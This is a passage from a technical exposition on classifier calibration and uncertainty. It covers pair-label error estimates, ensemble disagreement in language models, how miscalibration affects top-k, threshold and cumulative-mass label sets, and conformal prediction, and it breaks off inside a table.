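*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains a model with two labels per input. The model predicts both labels and receives the first before it predicts the second. If the model already has the true class probabilities, the first label adds no information, so a change in the second prediction means that the model did not have those probabilities.

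For a coin known to be fair, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 whether or not the model has received a first toss. Suppose instead that half of the coins have a 0.9 probability of heads and half have 0.1, and the model cannot tell them apart. After one head, the coin is nine times as likely to be the 0.9 kind, and the probability of another head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Johnson and colleagues turn the change into an estimate of the model's squared error for a label y:

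p(y) × (p(y given that the first label was y) − p(y))

Here it equals 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. This is exactly right, since 0.5 differs from the true probability of every coin by 0.4, whose square is 0.16. They prove that the value is always correct, on average over the inputs that the model does not distinguish, if the model's predictions for pairs are calibrated.

The estimate also gives intervals for the true probability. For example, if the estimated squared error is 0.0005, the true probability lies within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of such inputs. Barber showed that useful intervals are impossible without assumptions about the data, but this result does not apply here because it concerns data with one label per input.

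On the images with many judgments, Johnson and colleagues compared the estimated squared error with the actual one. They repeated the test on a harder version with extra classes and with the pixels in the middle of each image scrambled:

| Method | Estimated, original | Actual, original | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
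| Best pair-prediction model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error almost tripled on the harder version, but the disagreement between its members did not change. Networks of the same design trained on the same data can all miss the same pattern, and disagreement cannot reveal an error that every member makes.

Pair prediction also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on made-up questions about the digits of π, each with many true answers in different wordings. They divided each answer's ordinary probability by its probability after the model had been given that answer once. A low ratio suggests that the model lacked information, whereas the ratio stays near 1 if an answer is improbable only because it can be worded in many ways. Filtering by this ratio left no more false statements than the other methods did, including one that grouped answers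 by meaning. However, the theory assumes calibrated predictions for pairs of whole texts, and malformed answers sometimes had ratios far above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model.

Collecting two labels per input can be expensive, so it matters how many inputs are needed. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, studied this question for problems with two classes. They measured how far a model's reported probability and variance are from the true averages among inputs with the same report. With n pairs of labels, the error in their estimate of this distance shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n, and they proved that no method can make it shrink faster than 1/√n. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many inputs. The result requires adding a little random noise to the model's outputs before anyone uses them. Without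 that or some other restriction, more data might never reduce the error.

The same calculation can correct the model. In a simulation with 20 deliberately undertrained networks, a correction based on 20,000 pairs of labels raised the correlation between the networks' reported variance and the true variance from 0.10 to 0.74.

Ciosek and colleagues also used real votes, 20 on each of 300 tasks, to find items on which two workers would disagree. Workers disagreed on 46% of the items their method ranked highest, compared with 31% for a method that corrected only the average prediction and 50% for a perfect ranking. They built the model's scores so that neither the reported probability nor the reported variance was informative on its own. The comparison therefore shows that the extra information can matter, but not how often it does.

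### Unfamiliar inputs

Calibration of any order is an average over some population of inputs. Inputs of a kind that never occurs in that population don't affect the average, so a classifier can output any prediction for them and still be perfectly calibrated.

Predictions for inputs far from the training data are often very confident, because the classifier's formula extends the trend fitted to those data. For example, a classifier might have two labels whose scores differ by twice the value of some measurement. If the measurement is 1, the probability of the top label is 0.88. If it is 5, far beyond any value in the training data, the probability is 0.99995 and the entropy is less than 0.001 bits.

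Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, compared six methods on artificial two-class data. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test sets. None of the four deep-learning methods, which included ensembles, gave uncertainties that consistently reflected the lack of data far from the training examples. Grefsrud et al. used only three datasets and warn against generalizing from the study.

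Chance and lack of knowledge also explain why the aims conflict. After a single observation, of class 1, the observed frequency of class 1 is 100%, and a model that predicts this frequency has an entropy of zero. A model that starts by treating every value of the class probability as equally likely predicts 2/3 instead. Pulling predictions towards 0.5 makes them slightly wrong on average, but it protects against extreme errors where data are scarce. With plenty of data the pull becomes negligible, so it barely affects a calibration test on familiar inputs.

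In the experiments of Schweighofer and colleagues, an epistemic measure was the best detector of unfamiliar images for only one of 16 pairs of datasets, although many researchers expect unfamiliar inputs to raise epistemic uncertainty in particular. Total or aleatoric measures did better for the other 15. The team suggests that the familiar images may have had little label noise. If so, high entropy of any kind would be unusual for a familiar image. With moderately corrupted versions of familiar images, the epistemic measures were better.

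Wimmer and colleagues trained two kinds of model to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. Both kinds of uncertainty rose in an ensemble. In a Laplace approximation, which samples networks close to a single trained one, almost all of the increase was epistemic, and total uncertainty was about five times as high. The inputs were the same, so whether uncertainty was labeled "epistemic" depended largely on the method.

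### Disagreement among language models

Errors that every member shares also limit ensembles of language models, though perhaps less as the models grow. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split the avoidable log loss of an average member into two parts:

member's loss − lowest possible loss = (member's loss − ensemble's loss) + (ensemble's loss − lowest possible loss)

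They call the first difference on the right the spread. It is the loss that combining the members removes, and is zero when all members agree. Their method combines predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling, so the spread can be computed from the predictions alone. The last difference is the ensemble's remaining error, which disagreement among its members does not reveal. If every member reports 0.5 for coins whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the spread and the mutual information are both zero, and the standard split attributes the whole bit of entropy to chance.

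Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the spread for 72 combinations of public models, using web text from August 2026. In every family, the spread fell slowly as the models grew, scaling as the number of parameters to a power between −0.12 and −0.20. The hidden error fell faster, with powers between −0.24 and −0.33. For pairs of Qwen models, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the spread by about 24% and the hidden error by about 47%, so disagreement would account for a growing share of the avoidable loss.

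The size of that share is uncertain because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on human text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a range of 0.26 to 0.33 nats per byte for that loss, and the growth is slight at some values in the range. The measured decline in the spread does not depend on that loss.

They also estimated the avoidable loss for individual passages by treating a larger model's predictions as the truth. Among the larger public models, the spread predicted this estimate better than a single model's entropy did, as expected if entropy also includes the unavoidable uncertainty about the next token. But the larger model also makes errors, and the estimate misses any it shares with the smaller models. The spread was higher on specialized text such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, sometimes several times as high, so disagreement between models is some sign of less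 familiar material.

Training several large models from scratch is expensive, so engineers look for cheaper ways to build an ensemble. One is to train a single model partway, then continue training several copies of it with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that when members shared the first half of their training, their spread was about 63% smaller than that of independently trained members. For members that share the first 90%, they estimated a reduction of about 82% from a fitted curve. LoRA, which adds small trainable components to one finished or nearly finished model, reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train the whole model from the same point. The members of an ensemble made in this way can agree closely on a wrong prediction because they have nearly the same training history.

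## How miscalibration affects top-k lists and label sets

An app that identifies plants can show several candidate species instead of one and let the user compare them with the plant. The true species then needs to be among the candidates. A set of candidates is called a label set, and coverage is the fraction of inputs whose label set contains the true label. Several rules can turn a predictive distribution into a label set. They use the probabilities differently, so the same miscalibration can make the sets from one rule much worse and leave those from another unchanged.

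### Three rules and what they are best at

A top-k list contains the k most probable labels, with the same k for every input. A threshold set contains every label whose probability exceeds a cut-off, which is also the same for every input. A cumulative-mass set adds labels from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a target. For the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the top-2 list and the threshold set with a cut-off of 0.15 both contain the first two labels. The cumulative-mass set with a target of 95% contains all three.

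If the true class probabilities q(x) are known, each rule is the best possible solution to a different problem. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, survey these results:

| Rule | What has a fixed limit | What the rule minimizes |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k list | Number of labels for every input | Error rate |
| Threshold set | Average number of labels | Error rate |
| Threshold set | Average error rate | Average number of labels |
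| Cumulative-mass set | Probability of error for every input | Average number of labels |

The results for top-k lists and cumulative-mass sets follow from taking the most probable labels first. For threshold sets, suppose that missing the true label costs 1 and that every label in the set costs λ, perhaps because somebody has to check it. The expected cost of a set S is

1 − Σ_{k in S} q_k + λ × (number of labels in S) = 1 + Σ_{k in S} (λ − q_k)

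Adding a label lowers the loss only if q_k is greater than λ, so the set with the smallest loss contains exactly the labels with q_k above λ. No other rule with the same average set size can have a lower error rate, because its total loss would then be below the minimum.

Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, compare top-k lists with threshold sets that contain k labels on average, which they call average-k classification. In their main example, one third of the inputs have a certain label, one third are equally likely to have either of two labels, and one third are equally likely to have any of three:

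| True probabilities | Coverage of the top-2 list | Size of the threshold set | Coverage of the threshold set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 67% | 3 | 100% |

The top-2 list misses the true label for 1/3 × 1/3 = 11% of inputs. Threshold sets with a cut-off of 0.2 also contain two labels on average, but they always include the true label. Compared with the top-2 list, the threshold rule drops a second label with probability 0 from each certain input and adds a third label with probability 1/3 to each three-way input. The entropies are 0, 1 and 1.585 bits, so the effective numbers of labels are 1, 2 and 3. These match the set sizes only because the possible labels of each input are equally probable.

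Lorieul and colleagues also vary the example by giving the previously certain inputs probabilities of about 2/3 and 1/3. Removing the second label from those inputs now increases the error as much as adding a third label elsewhere reduces it, and both rules miss the true label about 11% of the time. In general, top-k lists are as good as threshold sets if a single cut-off separates the kth from the (k+1)th probability for every input. Inputs can meet this condition even if their uncertainty differs a good deal.

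### What full calibration guarantees

The stated coverage of a set is the sum of the reported probabilities of its labels. If a rule computes the set from the predictive distribution p alone, all inputs with the same p receive the same set S. The actual coverage is the fraction of these inputs whose true label is in S, which is Σ_{k in S} c_k, where c_k is the observed frequency of class k among them. Under full calibration, c = p, so actual coverage equals stated coverage for all three rules and for any other rule that uses only p. Each of the three is then also the best rule of its kind for someone who sees only p.

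If the classifier is miscalibrated, the stated and actual coverage of a set differ by at most half of Σ |p_k − c_k|. This is because p and c both sum to 1, so the total overestimate across classes equals the total underestimate, and each is half of Σ |p_k − c_k|.

Weaker forms of calibration do not give the same guarantee. Confidence calibration covers only the top label. The classifier in the earlier example with cats, dogs, cars and trucks was classwise calibrated, but for its first prediction, the top-2 list ("car" and "truck") had a stated coverage of 60% and an actual coverage of 40%.

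Full calibration makes the stated coverage correct, but the sets may still cover less than other sets of the same size. In the example of Lorieul and colleagues, three groups of inputs have six different labels between them. Suppose a classifier cannot tell the groups apart and always reports the overall label frequencies, (1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9). Its top-2 list has a correct stated coverage of 50%, but a top-2 list based on each group's true probabilities would cover 89%.

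### Top-k lists need only the right order

A classifier only has to rank labels correctly to find the k most probable ones. Chzhen and colleagues note that its scores need not even be probabilities. Temperature scaling keeps the labels in the same order, so it changes the stated coverage of a top-k list but not the labels in it, however overconfident the classifier was.

That change is not always an improvement. The blurred photograph from the first section had true probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and a prediction of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), which a temperature of 2 turns into (0.52, 0.28, 0.20):

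| List | Stated coverage before scaling | Stated coverage after scaling | True coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

The scaled figure is nearly right for one label but too low for two. The original figure for two labels was right by luck, because the gazelle's probability was 0.2 too high and the impala's 0.2 too low.

Errors in the order can substantially lower a top-k list's coverage. If the classifier had reported (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for this photograph, the top-2 list would have contained the dik-dik instead of the impala, and its coverage would have fallen from 0.9 to 0.6. The top-1 list would not have changed. A wrong order lowers coverage only if it changes which labels are in the list, and the loss is the difference in true probability between the label left out and the one that replaced it. Swapping two labels with nearly equal true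 probabilities therefore lowers coverage very little.

Vector and matrix scaling can change the order, so they can improve a top-k list or make it worse.

### Cumulative-mass sets need the right probabilities

A cumulative-mass set is much more sensitive, because the rule stops when the reported probabilities reach the target. With a target of 90%, an overconfident classifier stops too early and an underconfident one too late:

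| Reported distribution | Observed frequencies | Labels in the set | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 1 | 70% |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | 3 | 100% |
| (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 3 | 100% |

In the first row, a "90%" set covers only 70%. This shortfall of 20 points equals the upper limit, half of Σ |p_k − c_k|. A temperature of 1.88 turns the first prediction into the second, and the set grows to three labels because two would cover only 85%. In the third row, the classifier is underconfident, so the user has to check three labels when one would have been enough.

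Dabah and Tirer (2024) prove in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that, for any L, a temperature above 1 never raises the total probability of the L most probable labels. If a label set is built by adding the most probable labels until their total probability reaches a fixed target, correcting overconfidence this way can therefore make the set larger but never smaller.

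Chzhen and colleagues tested cumulative-mass sets on ImageNet with a 152-layer network. One label per image is not enough to measure the probability of error for each input, so they measured the error rate for each of the 1,000 classes, using 50 images per class. With the network's original probabilities, many classes had error rates above the intended limit. Temperature scaling greatly reduced these rates, but many were still too high. About 90% of the classes met the limit only after the researchers also raised the cumulative-mass target by a safety margin.

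The error rate for a class is an imperfect substitute, though. Suppose a class occurs only in inputs where its true probability is 0.05 and another label has the remaining 0.95. A cumulative-mass set with a target of 95% always leaves this class out. The probability of error is 5% for every input, as intended, but the error rate for the class is 100%. High error rates for some classes therefore don't prove the probabilities are wrong. The improvement after temperature scaling is better evidence that the original probabilities were too extreme.

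Threshold sets should be the smallest sets that meet a given limit on the average error rate. Cumulative-mass sets must meet a stricter limit, so they should be larger. Chzhen and colleagues also found that on PlantCLEF2015, a collection of plant photographs with 1,000 species, the cumulative-mass sets were sometimes smaller, even after temperature scaling. They suggest that the network's probabilities for this dataset were inaccurate.

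Even with accurate probabilities, the rule would still produce large sets when many labels each have a little probability. On ImageNet, a low limit on the error for every input led to sets that averaged far more than ten labels. These sets also missed the true label more often than top-k lists did at the same average size.

### Threshold sets compare labels across inputs

For a threshold set, the order of the labels within each input is not enough. The rule compares a label of one photograph with a label of another, and miscalibration can put them in the wrong order. Take two equally common photographs, F and G:

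| Photograph | True probabilities | Reported probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| F | (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | (0.9, 0.08, 0.02) |
| G | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |

The classifier is overconfident about F and gives the correct probabilities for G, and it ranks the labels correctly for both. An average size of 1.5 allows three labels in total for the two photographs. The three highest true probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, so F should get two labels and G one, for a coverage of (0.95 + 0.6)/2 = 77.5%. But the three highest reported probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, so F gets one label and G gets two, which lowers the coverage to (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 70%.

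Miscalibration does more harm at an average size of 2. The label with the next-highest reported probability is G's third, at 0.10, just ahead of F's second, at 0.08. G now has all three labels and F still has one, which gives a coverage of 75%. A top-2 list would cover 92.5%, the best possible at this size. The theorem that threshold sets are never worse than top-k lists assumes that the sets are built from the true probabilities, so it doesn't apply here.

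Entropy would not have been a good guide to the set sizes either. The true entropies of F and G are 1.23 and 1.30 bits, so a rule that gave longer lists to inputs with higher entropy would give the extra label to G. But adding a second label raises the probability that the list contains the correct class by 0.45 for F and only 0.3 for G.

No single temperature can repair this example, since the classifier is wrong about one photograph and right about the other. F's second label stays below G's at every temperature. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (November 2026) describes more flexible methods, which include temperature scaling as the simplest case and also allow a temperature that varies from input to input. Even a temperature chosen for F alone might not be enough. The one with the lowest expected log loss is about 3.1, which raises F's second label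 to 0.26, still below G's 0.30. A more general correction could turn F's prediction into the true probabilities without changing the order of its labels. All these methods preserve top-k lists but can change threshold sets.

Applying the same increasing function to every reported probability, such as squaring it without rescaling the results to sum to 1, preserves the order of labels both within and across inputs. An engineer could then restore the original label sets by moving the cut-off. Temperature scaling does rescale, so it can change the order across inputs. For example, a temperature of 2 leaves (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) unchanged but lowers the top probability in (0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15) from 0.55 to 0.39, so it falls from above the first input's 0.5 to below it.

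Moving the cut-off is an option only if the aim is a certain average set size or coverage. If the cut-off is derived from losses, as with λ = 0.2, those losses fix its value, so the reported probabilities have to be right. At this cut-off, F should have two labels, but the overconfident prediction gives it one.

Choosing a cut-off to reach a target coverage requires labelled inputs, but choosing one to reach a target average set size doesn't, because the true labels don't affect how many labels a set contains. In the ImageNet experiments of Chzhen and colleagues, the average set size settled near its target with fewer examples than the error rate did.

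### A limit on the harm

Lorieul and colleagues proved that inaccurate probabilities can raise the error rate of top-k lists and average-k sets only by a limited amount. Let S be the set computed from p and S* the best set, computed from q. Write p(S) and q(S) for the total reported and true probability of the labels in S. The increase in the probability of error for one input is q(S*) − q(S), which one can split into three parts:

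q(S*) − q(S) = [q(S*) − p(S*)] + [p(S*) − p(S)] + [p(S) − q(S)]

For top-k lists, the middle part is never positive, because S contains the k labels with the highest reported probabilities. For average-k sets, it can be positive for some inputs but not on average, since no other rule with the same average size collects more reported probability. In the other two parts, labels that belong to both sets cancel. What remains is at most the sum of |q_k − p_k| over the labels that belong to only one of the sets. Averaging over inputs and including all the labels gives

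increase in error rate ≤ E[Σ_k |q_k − p_k|]

If the probabilities are nearly right for most inputs, the sets must be nearly as good as possible.

Log loss also bounds the right side, which is at most √(2 E[KL(q‖p)]) by Pinsker's inequality, with the KL divergence in nats. As a classifier's log loss approaches the lowest possible value, its top-k lists and average-k sets must therefore approach the best possible ones. This is a theoretical reason to train with log loss even if the final product is a label set.

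The bound works in one direction only. Lorieul and colleagues themselves stress that poor probabilities need not lead to poor sets. For F, the differences between true and reported probabilities add up to 0.40 + 0.37 + 0.03 = 0.80, and for G they are zero, so the bound is 0.40 on average. The actual increases in error are much smaller, and for top-k lists there are none:

| Rule | Actual increase in error rate | Bound |
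|---|---|---|
| Top-1 or top-2 list | 0 | 0.40 |
| Threshold set, average size 1.5 | 0.075 | 0.40 |
| Threshold set, average size 2 | 0.175 | 0.40 |

In the worst case, however, the bound is nearly exact. Suppose one of two labels is certain, but the classifier gives it a probability of 0.49 and the other 0.51. The top-1 list is then always wrong, so its error probability rises from 0 to 1, while the bound on the increase is 1.02. A generally smaller bound would require knowing which errors the classifier makes.

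### Recalibrating a CIFAR-10 classifier

How much harm occurs in practice is a question for experiments. Lorieul and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recalibrated it on held-out images with three standard methods. They measured the error rates of top-k lists and average-k sets for every k from 1 to 10 and averaged the ten results:

| Recalibration method | Log loss (nats) | Mean top-k error | Mean average-k error |
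|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.379 | 0.0128 | 0.0088 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.244 | 0.0128 | 0.0087 |
| Vector scaling | 0.244 | 0.0129 | 0.0088 |
| Matrix scaling | 0.239 | 0.0126 | 0.0086 |

The fitted temperature was about 2.3, so the network had been strongly overconfident. Temperature scaling cut its log loss by more than a third. The top-k error did not change, as the theory implies, and the average-k error fell by about 1%. By comparison, switching from top-k lists to average-k sets without recalibration lowered the mean error by 31%.

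The 0.135-nat reduction in log loss was avoidable loss in the original predictions. Under the bound, that much avoidable loss could increase error by up to √(2 × 0.135) = 0.52, or 52 percentage points. The measured improvement was about a hundredth of a percentage point. For threshold sets, the original order across images must already have been nearly as good as any of the three methods could make it.

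Averaging over k makes all the errors look small, because a list of eight or nine labels out of ten almost always contains the right one, but it does not hide a large effect. If the mean of the ten error rates falls by 0.0001, their sum falls by about 0.001, so even if all of the fall occurred at a single k, the error rate there would have dropped by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Lorieul and colleagues saw the same pattern during training. After a certain point, the log loss on held-out images rose while the errors of both kinds of set kept falling. The network was becoming more overconfident, but its ranking of the labels was still improving. An engineer who wants good label sets should therefore monitor the error of the sets and not stop training just because log loss rises.

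### Tests with more classes

The example of F and G shows that miscalibrated threshold sets can be worse than top-k lists, but this never happened in Lorieul and colleagues' experiments. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, average-k sets did better than top-k lists with both 50,000 and 195 training images, and the gap was widest with few training images.

They also compared the two rules on larger datasets. On ImageNet, sets with an average of five labels had a 37% lower error rate than top-5 lists. Three quarters of the sets had fewer than five labels, but 5% had more than 20 and the largest had 78. With an average of three labels, the reduction was about 41% for 5,419 species of butterflies and moths, and about 16% for both plants and fungi. They did not recalibrate any of these networks because recalibration had helped so little on CIFAR-10.

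Dabah and Tirer did recalibrate networks with 100 and 1,000 classes. They chose the cut-off on labelled data so that threshold sets would cover 90% of inputs, and compared the average set size before and after temperature scaling:

| Dataset and network | Classes | Fitted temperature | Size before | Size after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 10 | 1.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 100 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.57 |
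| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 100 | 1.47 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.95 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1,000 | 1.02 | 2.73 | 2.76 |

The average can be below 1 because some sets are empty. The largest change was about 3%, so the result from CIFAR-10 holds for these datasets too. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found a negligible effect on threshold sets.

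Miscalibration does affect the size of the label sets that some rules produce. *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) tested a rule that relies mostly on the labels' ranks, using a ResNet152 on ImageNet. The rule's sets were smallest at a temperature of 1.3, which also gave the lowest expected calibration error, and they grew as calibration got worse.

All of these comparisons measure only what temperature scaling can correct. It applies the same correction to every input, so it helps little when a classifier is overconfident about some kinds of input and accurate about others, as with F and G. The small effects in the table are good evidence that uniform overconfidence does little harm to threshold sets, but much weaker evidence about the effect of uneven errors.

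### Rare classes

Uneven errors are most likely where training data are scarce. Pl@ntNet-300K contains about 306,000 photographs of 1,081 plant species, and nearly half of the species have fewer than 20 training images. Garcin, Servajean and colleagues (2023) trained a network on this dataset with ordinary log loss in *A two-head loss function for deep Average-K classification*. Sets averaging ten labels covered 97.1% of all test images, but average coverage for the rare species was only 46.6%.

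They attribute part of the problem to overconfidence, which produced many sets with only one label. A photograph might equally well show either of two similar species, but its training label names only one. Each training step on it raises the probability of the named species and lowers that of the other. These changes balance out over many similar photographs, but if there are only a few, the network can memorize their labels and become almost certain.

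Their remedy adds a second output layer to the network. During training, the first layer picks out the most plausible alternatives to each label, and the second layer treats these as further correct answers. For sets with an average of ten labels, this raised coverage of the rare species from 46.6% to 75.8%, and overall coverage from 97.1% to 98.2%. But for sets with an average of two labels, coverage of the rare species was slightly lower with the new method (23.8%) than with log loss (27.1%).

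This suggests that miscalibration harms threshold sets, but the new method may also have changed how the labels were ranked for each photograph. Garcin and colleagues did not test whether recalibrating the original network would have helped.

A later experiment makes it possible to separate the two explanations, at least roughly. Kasa, Lowe and Taylor (2026), in *Using Set Learning to Improve Set-Valued Classifiers on Long-tailed Data*, compared several training losses on the same plant photographs. Their own loss adds up the network's scores for three images, two of one species and one of another, and trains the network to name the species that appears twice. They calculated coverage separately for each species and then averaged, so that a rare species counted as much as a common one:

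| Training loss | Top-5 list | Threshold set, average size 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 67.6% | 72.5% |
| Log loss with smoothed labels | 69.9% | 75.9% |
| Three-image loss | 75.7% | 82.0% |

Smoothing moves a little probability from the correct label to all the others during training, which discourages certainty. The three-image loss improved threshold sets by 9.5 points and top-5 lists by 8.1 points. Top-5 lists depend only on the order of the labels within a photograph, so recalibration with a temperature could not have produced the top-5 gain. Most of the benefit for rare species probably came from ordering the labels better. Kasa and colleagues found smaller gains on BIOSCAN-5M, a collection of insect and other arthropod images, of 3.0 points for top-5 lists and 3.8 for threshold sets.

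Even perfect probabilities would not give rare species the same coverage as common ones. A threshold set minimizes the error rate over all photographs, and rare species have little effect on that rate because they appear in few photographs. If a photograph shows a common species with probability 0.95 and a rare one with probability 0.05, a cut-off of 0.1 correctly leaves out the rare one. If this is typical of the rare species' photographs, its coverage will be close to zero.

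If every species is to count equally, a photograph's weight must be inversely proportional to how common its species is. The value of including label k is then q_k divided by the species' share of all photographs. If the common species makes up 10% of the collection and the rare one 0.1%, the values for this photograph are 0.95/0.1 = 9.5 and 0.05/0.001 = 50, so the rare species should enter the set first. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) proposes a score that similarly adjusts each probability for how common the class is.

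After the adjustment, a one-label set for this photograph would contain the rare species and would be wrong 95% of the time. Adding the common species would make the set larger. On Pl@ntNet-300K and a second collection with 8,142 species, Ding and colleagues found that existing methods gave either small sets that covered rare species poorly or extremely large sets that covered them well. Their own methods let the user choose a compromise between the two.

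## Conformal prediction with miscalibrated probabilities

If a classifier is overconfident, adding its most probable labels until their total probability reaches 90% may produce sets that contain the true label for only 70% of inputs. Conformal prediction instead chooses the cut-off using held-out labelled data, so average coverage reaches the target however poor the probabilities are. Miscalibration still affects how large the label sets are and how evenly they cover different inputs.

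### The split conformal algorithm

The most common version, split conformal prediction, uses held-out examples that played no part in training the classifier. It needs a score that is high when a label fits the prediction badly, such as one minus the label's predicted probability. For a target coverage of 1 − α and n held-out examples, the steps are:

1. Compute the score of the true label for each held-out example.
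2. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
3. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the target is 80% and the nine held-out photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.82 and 0.95. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth score, 0.82. For the blurred photograph with the prediction (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the labels have scores of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.90, so the set contains the gazelle and the impala but not the dik-dik.

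With a target of 95%, the position would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the threshold is infinite and every set contains all the labels.

### Why average coverage holds

The score of the new photograph's true label and the nine held-out scores make ten in total. If all ten photographs come from the same population, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the lowest eight, which happens with probability 80%. Ties can only raise the coverage. In general, average coverage is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

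The argument also shows why step 2 uses n + 1. With ten held-out photographs, the eighth score would give coverage of only 8/11, or 73%, so the rule takes the ninth.

This argument holds even if the probabilities are wrong. If a classifier with 1,000 labels assigned its probabilities at random, its 90% prediction sets would still include the true label for 90% of inputs, but each set would contain about 900 labels.

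The argument requires the held-out and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Photographs from a different reserve may not meet it, and the classifier's own training images do not, because they usually have lower scores than new images.

The guarantee is an average over possible held-out samples as well as over new inputs. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the actual coverage varies more with 100 held-out examples than with 1,000. For a 90% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 1 point with 1,000.

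Good average coverage can also hide large differences between inputs. Suppose a classifier reports a confidence of 0.95 for half of its inputs, where it is right 82% of the time, and 0.85 for the other half, where it is right 98% of the time. One-label sets meet a 90% target, since they contain the true label 90% of the time overall, but the sets for the first half miss it 18% of the time. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every input. *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues, 2025) points out that no method can guarantee this without further assumptions about the data.

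### Threshold and cumulative scores

The score in the worked example, one minus the label's probability, is the one used in LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier). LAC produces threshold sets, and the conformal algorithm computes the cut-off.

APS (adaptive prediction sets) aims for more even coverage. A label's score is its own probability plus the probabilities of all the labels ranked above it. For the blurred photograph, the scores are 0.70, 0.90 and 1.00. These totals rise in large jumps, so a set can rarely match the target exactly. A randomized version smooths the jumps by multiplying the label's own probability by a random number u between 0 and 1:

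score = total probability of the higher-ranked labels + u × the label's own probability

With a threshold of 0.80, the gazelle is always in the set, because its score is at most 0.70. The impala has a score of 0.70 + 0.20u, so it is included when u is at most 0.5, which happens half the time. The dik-dik is never included. If the reported probabilities were right, coverage would be 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 80%.

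The same holds for any fully calibrated classifier. Label k occurs with probability p_k, and its score is spread evenly over an interval of length p_k. Together these intervals fill the range from 0 to 1, so the scores are uniform. The 80% threshold is therefore close to 0.80, and coverage is about 80% for every predictive distribution. The disadvantages are that two identical photographs can get different sets and that some sets are empty.

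RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds a penalty to a label's score for each place the label ranks below a chosen position. If the penalty is 0.05 per place and starts after the first place, the third label's score rises by 0.10. The penalty discourages long lists of improbable labels.

### Two studies of temperature scaling

Engineers often applied temperature scaling before conformal prediction, on the assumption that better probabilities would give better sets. Two studies tested this in 2024, both with the randomized versions of APS and RAPS. Dabah and Tirer used six combinations of network and dataset, a target of 90% and 100 random splits of the data. Temperature scaling barely changed the size of their LAC sets, but the others grew:

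| Dataset and network | APS size, before → after | RAPS size, before → after | APS class gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 4.70 → 4.88 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 2.98 → 4.27 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 | 5.0 → 2.4 |
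| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 1.03 → 1.11 | 0.94 → 1.05 | 3.0 → 2.2 |

The class gap is the difference between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, averaged over the 5% of classes where it is largest. Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout. The growth in set size was spread across many images. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, APS sets grew for about a third of the images, stayed the same size for about half, and shrank slightly for the rest.

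Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, tested six calibration methods on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100. Four of them show the pattern:

| Method | Expected calibration error | APS size | RAPS size |
|---|---|---|---|
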